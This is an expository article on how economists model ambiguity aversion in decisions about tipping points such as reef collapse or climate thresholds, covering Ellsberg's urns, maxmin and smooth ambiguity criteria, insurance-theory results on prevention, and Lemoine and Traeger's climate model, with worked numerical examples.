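# Ambiguity aversion and robust control in models of tipping-point management

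## Unknown thresholds, unknown probabilities and how economists model dislike of them

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known over unknown probabilities when the average probability is the same. Economists have built it into models of tipping points, which are irreversible changes in how a system behaves after it crosses a threshold. A clear lake can fill with algae, a coral reef can give way to seaweed, and melting ice may push the climate into a different regime. In these models, an imaginary planner sets policy for the whole system without knowing where the threshold is or how likely the next step is to cross it. Ambiguity aversion makes the planner stay further from the threshold only under certain conditions, and much of the research tries to identify them.

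### The planner's problem when the probabilities are known

Fishing on a reef brings in money today, but it also reduces the number of grazing fish, which makes the reef more likely to be overgrown by algae when the next bleaching event occurs. Similarly, emitting greenhouse gases brings immediate benefits, but each tonne moves the climate a little closer to an irreversible change.

Models link the activity to the danger through the hazard, the probability that the system tips in the next period (or per unit of time) given that it has not tipped yet. Suppose a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 5 degrees of warming, and the world has reached 2 degrees without tipping. The threshold must then lie in the remaining 3 degrees, so another half degree carries a hazard of one in six. The first half degree, from 1 to 1.5, carried a hazard of one in eight. In this version, a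 planner who stops at 2 degrees faces no further risk of tipping. Other models treat tipping as a random event whose hazard depends on the current state, so the danger lasts as long as pollution stays high or the fish stock stays low.

A threat of tipping does not always call for restraint, even when every probability is known. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2011), in *Optimal management with potential regime shifts*, analysed how such a threat changes the optimal harvest of a renewable resource. Without a threat, the best policy holds the stock *s* at the level where G′(s) = r, where G is the natural growth of the stock and r is the discount rate. At that level, leaving one more fish in the water yields the same return as selling it and investing the money. If there is a fixed hazard λ that the whole stock collapses, the rule becomes G′(s) = r + λ, because fish left in the water may be lost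 before they can be harvested. Since G′(s) falls as the stock rises, the optimal stock is smaller and the planner fishes harder. With r at 3% and λ at 2%, the planner behaves like someone who faces no threat and discounts at 5%.

If a larger stock lowers the hazard, the planner also has a reason to harvest less, and the net effect can go either way. Polasky and colleagues found a clearer result for shifts that slow the growth of the fish without killing them. A fixed hazard of such a shift has no effect on the harvest beforehand, while a hazard that falls as the stock rises makes the planner keep more fish in the water than with no threat. These results rely on the simplifying assumption that revenue is proportional to the catch, so that one more fish is worth the same before and after the shift.

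De Zeeuw and Zemel, in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, dropped that feature. Damage grows with the square of the accumulated pollution stock, and the shift makes every unit of the stock more harmful. A fixed hazard is then enough to lower pollution somewhat, because whatever the planner emits today may remain after the shift, when it does more harm. A hazard that rises with pollution lowers it further. If the hazard rises steeply enough, the planner pollutes even less before the shift than would be optimal after it. A "doomsday" event that reduces all future value to zero is an exception. With a fixed hazard, it again works like a higher discount rate, and pollution goes up.

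When policy can change the hazard, the planner has a reason for caution that is absent when the hazard is fixed. This caution is the baseline for measuring any effect of ambiguity.

### Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urns

The planners in both papers know exactly how the hazard depends on the state of the system. Nobody has such knowledge for most real tipping points, because the data are thin, different models give different answers, and experts disagree. In *Prise en compte de l'incertitude et impacts économiques des points de bascule*, a talk on climate tipping points, Berger (2023) sorts the uncertainty into layers. Risk is the randomness within a single, fully specified probability model. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which of several candidate models is right. Misspecification is the possibility that none of the candidates is right.

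The distinction between risk and ambiguity goes back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921, but for decades many theorists doubted that it affected behaviour. If people bet as though they assigned a probability to every event, all uncertainty can be treated as risk. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, published in 1961 by the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg, gave an example in which many people do not bet that way.

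Two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. One has 50 of each colour, and the other has an unknown mix, with anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. A player names a colour, draws one ball, and wins $100 if the colour matches. Within either urn, most people do not care which colour they bet on. Given a choice between urns, though, most prefer the known urn whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn is consistent with both preferences. Preferring the known urn for red implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

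A second version uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with yellow added as a winning colour to each bet. These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed for rational choice. Under this principle, a feature that two options share should not affect the choice between them.

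Ellsberg had gathered these responses informally, "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though he cited an almost identical experiment by John Chipman with similar results. He was more interested in what people did after someone explained the inconsistency to them. A number of them, including Savage, wanted to keep their choices. A small minority preferred the unknown urn, and some people followed the axioms throughout.

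The majority's choices reflect unease about the quality of the information behind the odds rather than simple pessimism about outcomes. As Ellsberg noted, every one of these bets has the same worst outcome, winning nothing, so someone who looked only at worst outcomes would be indifferent among them. Ellsberg called this quality of the information ambiguity and made it depend on the information's amount, type, reliability and "unanimity". Ambiguity can therefore be high even when there is plenty of evidence, if that evidence conflicts. Many tipping points fit this description better than they fit that of an urn about which one knows nothing.

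### Formulas for ranking policies

To model a planner with this attitude, economists need a rule that turns several candidate models into one ranking of policies. The expected utility of policy *a* if model *m* is correct is U(a, m), the sum of the utilities of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability under *m*. The planner also gives each model a subjective weight μ(m) between 0 and 1.

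Subjective expected utility, the standard criterion that Savage's axioms support, takes the weighted average:

V(a) = Σ μ(m) · U(a, m)

A planner who ranks policies by their average expected utility across models is ambiguity neutral. Berger and Marinacci (2017), in *Model Uncertainty in Climate Change Economics*, show that disagreement among the models then has no effect, because this average gives the same ranking as a single model with the average probabilities. If the planner weights two experts equally, estimates of 1% and 9% are equivalent to two estimates of 5%.

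The maxmin criterion keeps only the least favourable model:

V(a) = min U(a, m), with the minimum taken over all candidate models

The planner then chooses the policy whose worst-case expected utility is highest. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about choice. One axiom captures ambiguity aversion by requiring that a person who is indifferent between two bets likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either. In the unknown urn, someone who is indifferent between red and black can toss a fair coin to pick the colour, which makes the chance of winning exactly 50% whatever the urn contains. An ambiguity-averse person values that hedge. The rule also reproduces the usual answers in the three-colour version. A bet on black wins with a probability between 0 and 2/3, so its worst case is 0, which is worse than the known 1/3 for red. A bet on "red or yellow" has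 a worst case of 1/3, which is worse than the known 2/3 for "black or yellow".

The smooth ambiguity model keeps all the models and all the weights, but it passes each model's expected utility through a function φ before averaging:

V(a) = Σ μ(m) · φ(U(a, m))

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) proposed this criterion in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. If φ is a straight line, the planner is ambiguity neutral and the ranking is again Savage's. If φ is concave, so that it flattens out as expected utility rises, the planner gives a loss under a bad model more weight than an equal gain under a good model. Economists represent risk aversion in the same way, with a concave utility function, but here the concave function applies to expected utilities rather than outcomes. Such a planner dislikes uncertainty across models more than randomness within a model. Klibanoff and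 colleagues illustrate this with a manager who takes advice from several experts. A 20% guess that a particular expert is the best informed feels less reliable than a 20% chance in a lottery, and calls for more care.

Robust control starts from a single best-guess model that the planner does not fully trust. The planner imagines an adversary who distorts the model in the most harmful direction, subject to a penalty that grows with the size of the distortion. The planner then picks the policy that does best against this adversary. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, judge the approach better suited to a planner who clearly prefers one model but doubts its details than to a planner with several rival models of equal standing. However, Berger and Marinacci show that robust control ranks policies the same way as the smooth model with an exponential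 φ if the adversary distorts the weights on the models and the penalty is measured by relative entropy (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another).

### An example with two models

Suppose a planner has two models of a catastrophe and gives each a weight of one half. The probability of catastrophe is 1% under the optimistic model and 9% under the pessimistic one. Utility is 1 without a catastrophe and 0 with one, so expected utility is 0.99 and 0.91, respectively.

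The ambiguity-neutral planner averages the two and acts on 5%. The maxmin planner acts on 9%.

If the smooth planner has φ(U) = −exp(−10U), the slope of φ at 0.91 is exp(0.8), or about 2.2, times its slope at 0.99. A small improvement under the pessimistic model therefore counts about 2.2 times as much as the same improvement under the optimistic one. The equal weights become about 0.69 and 0.31, and the planner acts on a probability of 0.69 × 9% + 0.31 × 1%, or about 6.5%.

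The planner acts on the 6.5% figure when making small policy adjustments, such as deciding how much to give up for a little more utility in the event of a catastrophe. The known probability that the same planner would consider exactly as bad as the present situation is lower, about 5.8%. A statement that an ambiguity-averse planner "behaves as if" the probability were some value could refer to either number, so the reader needs to know which one is meant.

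The coefficient of 10 has meaning only relative to the scale of utility. If utility ran from 0 to 100, a coefficient of 0.1 would describe the same planner. Raising the coefficient on the original scale moves the planner towards maxmin. At 100, the pessimistic model gets almost all the weight and the planner acts on 9.0%.

Maxmin can also be milder than in the example. Berger and Marinacci stress that Gilboa and Schmeidler's version takes the worst case over the set of probabilities the planner considers reasonable, which need not include the most extreme model. A planner who thinks the pessimistic model deserves a weight between 0.3 and 0.7 takes 0.7 as the worst case and acts on 6.6%. On this one problem, that planner behaves almost the same as the smooth one.

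### Higher probabilities, wider disagreement and stronger aversion

Arguments for caution about tipping points often conflate three changes that the example can separate. The table shows the probability each planner acts on, where *k* is the coefficient in φ(U) = −exp(−kU).

| Change | Neutral | Smooth | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: models at 1% and 9%, k = 10 | 5% | 6.5% | 9% |
| Higher average probability: 3% and 11%, k = 10 | 7% | 8.5% | 11% |
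| More spread in beliefs: 0% and 10%, k = 10 | 5% | 7.3% | 10% |
| More aversion to the same spread: 1% and 9%, k = 20 | 5% | 7.7% | 9% |

A higher average probability of tipping affects every planner, even one who is neutral towards ambiguity, so reacting to it does not reveal a planner's attitude towards unknown probabilities. A wider spread of possible probabilities around the same average does not affect the neutral planner. Greater ambiguity aversion makes the planner more sensitive to that spread without changing the world or anyone's beliefs about it.

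In practice, the average probability and the spread between models tend to change together. If a new study adds a third model at 20% and the planner weights all three equally, the average rises from 5% to 10% and the spread widens. If the planner then tightens policy, that is not evidence of ambiguity aversion, because an ambiguity-neutral planner might have done the same.

The smooth model has become popular in this field partly because economists can vary the planner's beliefs, represented by the models and their weights, separately from the planner's attitude to ambiguity, represented by φ. The two are harder to separate with maxmin. When an economist widens the set of probabilities over which the planner takes the worst case, the wider set could represent poorer information, a more nervous planner, or both, and Klibanoff and colleagues object that the criterion does not distinguish between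 these. The economist can insist that the set represents only information, but then every planner has the most extreme attitude possible, and the economist cannot study the effect of slightly more or less aversion.

Economists have disputed whether the smooth model achieves the separation. Larry Epstein challenged it in 2010 with Ellsberg-style thought experiments. A reply, *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, found that the model handles those cases without difficulty and that they even illustrate its advantages over maxmin. Another question is how anyone could observe the planner's weights. The original derivation relied on preferences over bets about which model is correct, and such bets are hard to settle. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derived the same formula from preferences over acts with ordinary uncertain consequences. In particular, they study a decision-maker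 who believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. That belief is easier to hold about a repeated gamble than about a threshold that a system crosses once.

### Why a higher probability does not settle how much prevention to buy

All the ambiguity-averse planners in the example act on a probability above 5%, but whether they spend more on prevention depends on what the spending achieves.

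Self-insurance is spending that lowers the loss if the catastrophe happens, and self-protection is spending that lowers its probability. In climate policy these are called adaptation and mitigation, respectively. De Zeeuw and Zemel give the example of the Netherlands, which can strengthen its dikes against a rise in sea level that it cannot prevent alone. The two can work against each other. In their model, just having the option to adapt later leads the planner to emit more now. Calling one planner "more cautious" than another is therefore too vague, so precaution here means more self-protection than an ambiguity-neutral planner would choose.

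The value of self-insurance depends mainly on the probability the planner acts on. Suppose a sea wall would raise utility in the catastrophe from 0 to 0.1. The wall helps only if the catastrophe happens, so the neutral planner values it at 5% of 0.1, the smooth planner at roughly 6.5% of 0.1 and the maxmin planner at 9% of 0.1.

Self-protection is different because it changes the probabilities themselves, and may change them by different amounts in different models. If a measure cuts the probability by one fifth in both models, from 1% to 0.8% or from 9% to 7.2%, it is worth a guaranteed utility gain of 0.010 to the neutral planner, about 0.013 to the smooth planner and 0.018 to the maxmin planner. Ambiguity aversion therefore raises the willingness to pay for this measure. If the measure instead cuts the probability by one percentage point in both models, to 0% or 8%, it is worth exactly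 0.010 to all three planners. Ambiguity aversion adds nothing to its value in this case because the gap between the two models' probabilities stays the same.

The order can reverse. Some measures work only if the optimistic model is correct, because under the pessimistic model the system is already too far gone. A measure that removes the 1% and leaves the 9% untouched is worth 0.005 to the neutral planner, 0.003 to the smooth planner and nothing to the maxmin planner, so the planners who act on the higher probabilities invest less in it.

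The comparison also depends, in a richer model, on the price and timing of self-protection and on the planner's wealth. In the fishery from the known-probability baseline, where the hazard of total collapse is fixed, a planner who treats that hazard as 6.5% a year instead of 5% adds the larger number to the discount rate and fishes harder. For greenhouse gases, Heal and Millner report that ambiguity aversion can raise or lower the optimal amount of abatement.

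## When disliking ambiguity raises or lowers prevention in two-period theory

Insurance economists have studied whether ambiguity aversion raises or lowers prevention in small models with one planner, one possible loss and a single decision about how much to spend. The planner pays before the loss can occur in two-period models, and at the same time in one-period models. Ambiguity aversion lowered self-protection in one early paper and raised it in another, but the two papers made different assumptions about how spending affects the disagreement between models. The effect also depends on when the planner pays and how much money is worth in a catastrophe.

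### Effort under the pessimistic model

Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, start from a general lemma about a planner with smooth ambiguity preferences who chooses a level of effort *e*. Let U(e, m) be expected utility if model *m* is correct, and let B(m) be the change in that expected utility from a little more effort, net of its cost. An ambiguity-neutral planner raises effort until the average of B across models is zero:

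Σ μ(m) · B(m) = 0

Call this level e\*. At the same level, an ambiguity-averse planner gains from a little more effort if the following sum is positive:

Σ μ(m) · φ′(U(e\*, m)) · B(m)

Here φ′ is the slope of φ, which is steeper for models with lower expected utility. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Since the average of B is zero at e\*, the sum equals the covariance between φ′ and B. If effort is worth more under models with lower expected utility, φ′ and B are high in the same models, so the covariance is positive and the averse planner chooses more effort than e\*. If effort is worth more under models with higher expected utility, the covariance is negative and the averse planner chooses less.

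The argument assumes that welfare has a single peak as effort rises, so the slope at e\* shows whether the best effort is above or below e\*. The condition is also necessary for a general result. If effort is worth less under the worse model in some pair, Alary and colleagues can construct a case in which ambiguity aversion lowers effort by putting all the weight on that pair.

In the example with models at 1% and 9%, the slopes φ′ gave distorted weights of about 0.31 on the optimistic model and 0.69 on the pessimistic one. Suppose three policies cost the same and the planner pays for them in advance. The table uses those weights to value each policy in percentage points of catastrophe probability.

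| Policy | Neutral (0.5, 0.5) | Smooth (0.31, 0.69) | Maxmin (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the hazard in both models | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Cut the hazard by 0.5 points in both models | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remove the hazard in the optimistic model only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

If each policy costs the equivalent of 0.4 points, the neutral planner is willing to buy any of them, while the smooth planner turns down the one that works only in the optimistic model. The neutral planner is also indifferent between the last two policies, and the smooth planner is not. (The 3.3 uses the weights that apply before the policy. Halving the hazard also halves the gap between the models, which moves the weights back towards equality, and the exact value is about 3.1.)

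### Self-insurance rises

Spending that reduces the loss, known as self-insurance, easily passes the test. A sea wall, for example, helps only if the catastrophe happens, so it is worth more under the pessimistic model, which also has the lower expected utility. Alary and colleagues conclude that ambiguity aversion raises self-insurance, generalising Arthur Snow's earlier result for two outcomes.

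The following example applies here and to self-protection. Suppose utility is the square root of consumption, and consumption is $100 without a catastrophe and $25 with one. Utility is then 10 or 5. An extra dollar adds 0.05 to utility without a catastrophe and 0.10 with one, because a dollar is worth more to people who have less. The possible probabilities of catastrophe are again 1% and 9%. The gap between the two utilities is now 5 instead of 1, so an exponential φ with a coefficient of 2 describes the same smooth planner as before, who acts on a probability of about 6.5%.

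The neutral planner would pay up to 9.5 cents, whether or not the catastrophe happens, to have one more dollar if it does. This is the expected benefit of that dollar, 5% × 0.10, divided by the expected cost of each dollar paid, 95% × 0.05 + 5% × 0.10. The smooth planner makes the same calculation with 6.5% in place of 5%, and 93.5% in place of 95%, and would pay up to 12.2 cents.

The result requires the ambiguity to be concentrated on one outcome, meaning that experts may dispute its probability but must agree on the relative probabilities of all the others. This condition holds automatically if the only possibilities are tipping with a known loss and not tipping, but it fails if experts also dispute whether tipping would do moderate or severe damage. Without the condition, even the result for ordinary insurance can fail. Alary and colleagues infer this from Gollier's 2011 work on portfolios,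 in which ambiguity aversion can lead an investor to hold more of an ambiguous asset.

The insured outcome must also be worse than the certainty equivalent of the others (the sure amount that the planner would consider as good as facing them). The result reverses if the insured outcome is unusually good, because adding money there widens the gap between the models' expected utilities.

### Why willingness to pay for self-protection can fall

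Alary and colleagues then consider spending that lowers the probability of the loss by the same amount in every model. The planner pays in the same period, whether or not the loss occurs.

1. Taking one percentage point off the probability replaces a utility of 5 with a utility of 10 one time in a hundred. That gain is 0.05 under the optimistic model and 0.05 under the pessimistic one, so changing the weights does not affect it.
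2. The smooth planner puts more weight on the pessimistic model and acts as if the loss were more likely, at 6.5% instead of 5%.
3. A dollar spent on prevention is a dollar less in every outcome, including the catastrophe, when it would have been worth twice as much.
4. A planner who considers the catastrophe more likely therefore expects the dollar to hurt more. The expected cost in utility rises from 0.0525 to 0.0533 per dollar.
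5. With the same benefit and a higher cost, willingness to pay per percentage point falls from 95.2 cents to 93.9 cents.

In terms of the lemma, effort is worth slightly less under the pessimistic model, so the covariance is negative. The planner is no less worried about the catastrophe, and would pay more than an ambiguity-neutral planner to remove the danger completely, because that would also remove the ambiguity. Alary and colleagues prove that ambiguity aversion raises this willingness to pay whatever the structure of the ambiguity.

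With more than two outcomes, they also assume decreasing absolute risk aversion, which means that people will pay less to avoid a given gamble as they get richer. An extra dollar is not necessarily worth most in the outcome the planner is trying to prevent, because some of the other outcomes may also leave the planner poor. Ambiguity aversion lowers willingness to pay if consumption in that outcome is low enough for a dollar to be worth more there than on average in the other outcomes. Under decreasing absolute risk aversion, there is also an intermediate range where ambiguity aversion raises willingness to pay, because the outcome is bad enough to be worth preventing but a dollar is worth more on average in the other outcomes.

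The same conditions determine the optimal amount of self-protection. Alary and colleagues find that an ambiguity-averse planner has a further reason to reduce effort if effort makes the models' predictions differ more, because the benefit of effort is then smallest under the pessimistic model.

### Effort that also shrinks the disagreement

Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same smooth preferences and one-period timing. Snow assumed that effort cuts the probability by the same proportion in every model. A measure that cuts it by a tenth lowers the optimistic model's probability from 1% to 0.9% and the pessimistic model's from 9% to 8.1%, so the gap between them narrows from 8 percentage points to 7.2. Because effort reduces the probability by more under the pessimistic model, ambiguity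 aversion raises self-protection.

The extra cost identified by Alary and colleagues is still present in Snow's model, but the extra benefit outweighs it. With two models and two outcomes, the lemma reduces to one inequality. The averse planner chooses more self-protection if

s > (u′(C) − u′(N)) / (u(N) − u(C))

where *s* is the share of the gap between the models' probabilities that one more dollar of effort closes, C is consumption in the catastrophe and N is consumption without it. The numerator is the additional pain of paying a dollar in the catastrophe, and the denominator is the utility that avoiding the catastrophe saves.

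In the numerical case, the right-hand side is (0.10 − 0.05) / 5, or 1%, so each extra dollar must close more than 1% of the 8-point gap, or 0.08 points. At the neutral planner's optimum, the last dollar must take about 1.05 points off the average probability to be worth spending. Under Snow's assumption, the gap shrinks in the same proportion as the average, by about 21% per dollar, far above the threshold. If the cut is uniform, *s* is zero and the inequality fails.

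Snow's result holds for any risk-averse planner with two outcomes. At the neutral optimum, the reduction in the average probability must justify the full cost of a dollar spent on prevention, including the cost when no catastrophe occurs. The inequality requires only that the reduction in the gap justify the additional cost of paying in the catastrophe. When the gap and the average shrink in proportion, the second requirement follows from the first.

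In this example, a very slight narrowing of the gap is enough to reverse the fall in self-protection. A larger narrowing is needed when the catastrophe leaves people extremely poor. If consumption fell to $1 instead of $25, each dollar spent on self-protection would have to narrow the gap by 0.4 points to reverse the fall, while the last dollar would lower the average by only about 0.8 points.

For a real tipping point, the answer depends on what the experts disagree about. If they disagree about how sensitive the system is to warming, one expert may think each tonne of emissions adds nine times as much hazard as another expert thinks it does. Cutting emissions then works roughly as Snow assumes. If they agree on the effect of each tonne but disagree about a background hazard that would exist without any emissions, cutting emissions lowers both estimates by the same amount, as in the basic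 case of Alary and colleagues. If the pessimists believe the system has already passed the point of no return, cutting emissions lowers only the optimists' estimate, which widens the gap between the two.

### Paying before the uncertainty resolves

*The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (Berger, 2014) changed the timing so that the planner pays in the first period and faces the possible loss in the second. Berger's example is a young person who takes up sport to lower the risk of a heart attack in old age. An earlier version, *Does Ambiguity Aversion Raise the Optimal Level of Effort?*, applies the same structure to mitigation and adaptation against an uncertain climate catastrophe.

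With the discount factor set to one, the planner maximises

V(e) = u(w₁ − e) + φ⁻¹( Σ μ(m) · φ(U(e, m)) )

where w₁ is first-period wealth and U(e, m) is now expected utility in the second period. The inverse function φ⁻¹ converts the ambiguity-adjusted average back into units of utility, so that the planner can add it to first-period utility. The cost of effort appears only in the first term, which contains no disputed probability. A more pessimistic planner no longer expects the bill to hurt more, and the mechanism that lowered self-protection disappears.

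The benefit now depends on how ambiguity aversion changes with the planner's situation. Suppose effort cuts the probability equally in every model, and so raises expected utility in each by the same small amount *c*. If φ is exponential, absolute ambiguity aversion is constant and the second term of V also rises by exactly *c*. The ambiguity-averse planner then chooses the same effort as the ambiguity-neutral one, and Berger points out that a maxmin planner does too.

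If absolute ambiguity aversion decreases as expected utility rises, the planner minds a given disagreement between models less when expected utility is higher under all of them. A uniform improvement then brings *c* and also makes the planner mind the remaining disagreement less, so it is worth more than *c* and self-protection rises. If absolute ambiguity aversion increases, the improvement is worth less than *c*. Berger calls non-increasing absolute ambiguity aversion "ambiguity prudence", by analogy with the prudence that leads people to save more when their future income is risky. This condition is stronger than a positive third derivative of φ, which other economists also call ambiguity prudence.

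When effort narrows the gap between models, ambiguity prudence in Berger's sense guarantees more self-protection. It also guarantees more self-insurance against a bad outcome in which the ambiguity is concentrated. Economists have little direct evidence on whether absolute ambiguity aversion decreases, but the result for a narrowing gap requires only that it does not increase. Exponential, power and logarithmic functions all meet that condition.

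Berger considers a narrowing gap natural in many situations and a widening one implausible. This seems right for the heart attack example, since exercise probably helps most when the risk is high. Berger's view is less convincing for a threshold that some experts believe the system has already crossed.

Berger's two-period model also leaves out saving. A planner who pays for prevention by drawing down savings or investing less is poorer in the second period, including when the catastrophe occurs. This is a weaker form of the cost that Alary and colleagues identified. For a whole economy, its size depends on whether abatement mostly displaces consumption or investment.

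### Catastrophes in which money has little value

Alary and colleagues' planner is reluctant to pay because the survivors of the catastrophe will need the money, but a fatal catastrophe may leave no survivors. *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion* (Treich, 2010) examines this case for individual risks of death. The value of a statistical life is the rate at which a person trades wealth for a lower probability of dying. Someone who pays $50 to lower that probability by one in 100,000 has a value of a statistical life of $5 million.

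When the probability of death *p* is known, the standard formula is

value of a statistical life = (U_alive − U_dead) / ((1 − p) · U′_alive + p · U′_dead)

The numerator is the utility gained by surviving, and the denominator is the expected utility lost by giving up a dollar. U_dead can be above zero if the person cares about leaving a bequest. Usually a dollar is worth more to someone alive than as part of a bequest, so a higher *p* lowers the denominator and raises willingness to pay. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect, since people who will probably die have little reason to hold on to their money.

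An ambiguity-averse person acts as if death were more probable, which has the same consequence. Treich found that ambiguity aversion raises the value of a statistical life if the marginal utility of wealth is higher when alive than when dead. His calculation is the same as that of Alary and colleagues, except that one term has the opposite sign. The right-hand side of the inequality above becomes negative, so a uniform cut in the probability is enough to make the ambiguity-averse planner spend more.

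The effect appears to be small. In the working-paper version of *The Value of a Statistical Life under Ambiguity Aversion* (2008), Treich concluded that ambiguity aversion can hardly justify the large premium that environmental policy seems to place on preventing ambiguous risks. He also warned that a higher value of a statistical life does not guarantee more self-protection. Ambiguity aversion lowers the marginal cost of effort when the risk is fatal, but it may also lower the marginal benefit, as happens when a measure works mainly in the optimistic model.

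Treich compared an ambiguous risk with a known one. Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey (2018), in *The Value of a Statistical Life Under Changes in Ambiguity*, compared two ambiguous risks and found that more ambiguity can lower willingness to pay. Suppose the average risk of death is 50%. In the less ambiguous situation, the risk is 30% in one model and 70% in another, and the two have equal weight. In the more ambiguous situation, the 70% model keeps its weight of one half, but the 30% model is split into one at 0% with a weight of one eighth and one at 40% with a weight of three eighths. This spreads the estimates out without changing their average. Yet if utility runs from 0 to 1, a planner with an exponential φ and a coefficient of 10 acts as if the risk were about 69.3% in the first situation and 68.9% in the second. The figure falls because such a planner largely ignores a model as favourable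 as 30% but gives a little more weight to one at 40%.

The difference is tiny, and the example needs an average risk of at least 50%, so it mainly shows that no general rule exists. Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that a wider spread does raise the value of a statistical life if the planner's ambiguity prudence (a positive third derivative) is not too strong.

Some of these complications come from the smooth model, in which the planner responds to the full distribution of the disagreement. Peter and Toquebeuf (2025), in *Mean-preserving capacities*, instead use a form of Choquet expected utility, which replaces probabilities with decision weights that need not add up to one. The weight on each event lies in an interval centred on its subjective probability, and a wider interval represents more ambiguity. They apply this criterion to self-insurance, self-protection and the value of a statistical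 life, and report that it often needs fewer additional assumptions than other models.

### How large each effect is in the example

The theoretical papers mostly establish the direction of an effect, but the example with models at 1% and 9% also gives a sense of its size. The table compares the smooth planner's willingness to pay for a small measure with the neutral planner's when both start from the same situation. All rows use the weights of 0.31 and 0.69, and the row for decreasing ambiguity aversion uses a power function for φ that produces those weights.

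| Setting | Same cut in both models | Same proportional cut in both | Cut in the optimistic model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill also due in the catastrophe, which cuts consumption from $100 to $25 | −1.4% | +29% | −39% |
| Bill paid a period earlier, constant ambiguity aversion | 0% | +30% | −38% |
| Bill paid a period earlier, decreasing ambiguity aversion | +0.8% | +31% | −38% |
| Fatal catastrophe, money worthless to the dead | +1.6% | +33% | −37% |

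The timing of payment, ambiguity prudence and the value of money in the catastrophe determine the sign of the effect only in the first column, where the effects are very small. The effects are larger if the catastrophe is more severe but survivable. If consumption falls to $1, for example, the −1.4% becomes about −9%. Even then, the most important factor is whether the measure works in the pessimistic model, which depends on the lake, reef or ice sheet and not on the planner's attitude to ambiguity.

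## Lemoine and Traeger's model of ambiguous tipping points

The insurance models describe a single decision about a single possible loss, whereas a planner facing a climate threshold decides again every year, learns from each year without tipping, and can still change policy after the system tips. In *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, Lemoine and Traeger (2012) built ambiguity aversion into a model with all of these features. They later published the analysis of ambiguity as *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016). With welfare before and after tipping held fixed, ambiguity aversion makes the planner value a cut in a small hazard more and a cut in a large hazard less. In their climate simulations, the annual hazard is small, and aversion raises the carbon tax slightly.

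### Welfare before and after tipping

Let S be the state of the world at the start of a year, which includes the capital stock, the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, the temperature and the date. The planner chooses emissions *x*, which bring utility u(x, S) now and lead to a new state S′ next year. The discount factor is β. Once the system has tipped, welfare under the best available policy is

V₁(S) = max { u(x, S) + β · E[V₁(S′)] }

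The expectation E averages over ordinary year-to-year swings in temperature, whose probabilities come from a long record. Before tipping, next year's welfare depends on whether the system crosses the threshold in the meantime, which happens with hazard *h*:

V₀(S) = max { u(x, S) + β · E[(1 − h) · V₀(S′) + h · V₁(S′)] }

Because tipping is irreversible, the planner can solve the first equation without the second and then insert V₁ into the second. The loss from tipping, V₀ − V₁, therefore depends on how much carbon is in the atmosphere when the system tips and on how well the planner can respond afterwards. Many earlier climate models with catastrophes instead specified this loss in advance.

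Ambiguity aversion enters through a concave function *f*, which does the same job as φ in the smooth ambiguity model:

V₀(S) = max { u(x, S) + β · E[ f⁻¹( (1 − h) · f(V₀(S′)) + h · f(V₁(S′)) ) ] }

The expression inside the expectation is Veff, the ambiguity-adjusted value of the tipping lottery. It is the certain level of welfare that the planner would consider as good as facing the lottery. The function *f* applies only to the uncertainty about tipping. The planner still takes an ordinary average over the weather, so a linear *f* gives the previous equation.

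Suppose V₀ is 100, V₁ is 25, the hazard is 5% and *f* is the square root. The neutral planner values the lottery at 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 25, or 96.25. The averse planner averages the square roots, which gives 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5 = 9.75, and squares the result to get 95.06.

### A hazard that depends on how far the planner has explored

In the climate application, the system tips when the temperature passes an unknown threshold. The planner believes that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature reached so far, T, and an upper bound T̄. If next year's temperature is T′, the hazard is

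h = (T′ − T) / (T̄ − T)

as long as T′ lies between T and T̄, and zero if the temperature does not rise. In the base case T̄ is 4.27°C above the temperature of 1900. This puts the average threshold at 2.5°C for a planner who starts in 2005, when warming was 0.73°C. A rise of 0.025°C carries a hazard of about 0.8% at 1°C of warming and about 1.4% at 2.5°C, where less of the range remains. Without any threat of tipping, the best policy would let warming peak at 3.33°C. The prior therefore includes a chance of roughly 27% that the threshold is too high to matter.

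Temperatures that have already been reached are safe, so only emissions that push the temperature past its previous maximum add to the hazard. The cost of emissions therefore jumps at that maximum. If temperature responded to carbon dioxide immediately, a planner could hold the temperature exactly there and wait for abatement to become cheaper. When Lemoine and Traeger ran a simplified version of the model without any delay, the best policy held the temperature constant for most of the next century.

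In the full model, warming lags behind emissions, and the plateau disappears. The temperature stops rising only after the carbon dioxide concentration has started to fall, and holding the temperature at its peak would then usually require emissions to rise again. Because of the lag, one year's emissions also have little effect on the next year's temperature, so most of the tipping risk they create comes later.

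### Two ways in which tipping changes the cost of an emission

At the optimum, the utility from one more unit of emissions equals its discounted expected cost. Let D₀ be the welfare that the unit destroys next year if the system has not tipped and D₁ the welfare it destroys if the system has tipped, and let h′ be the amount by which it raises the hazard. For a neutral planner, differentiating the tipping lottery with respect to emissions gives

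cost = D₀ + h · (D₁ − D₀) + h′ · (V₀ − V₁)

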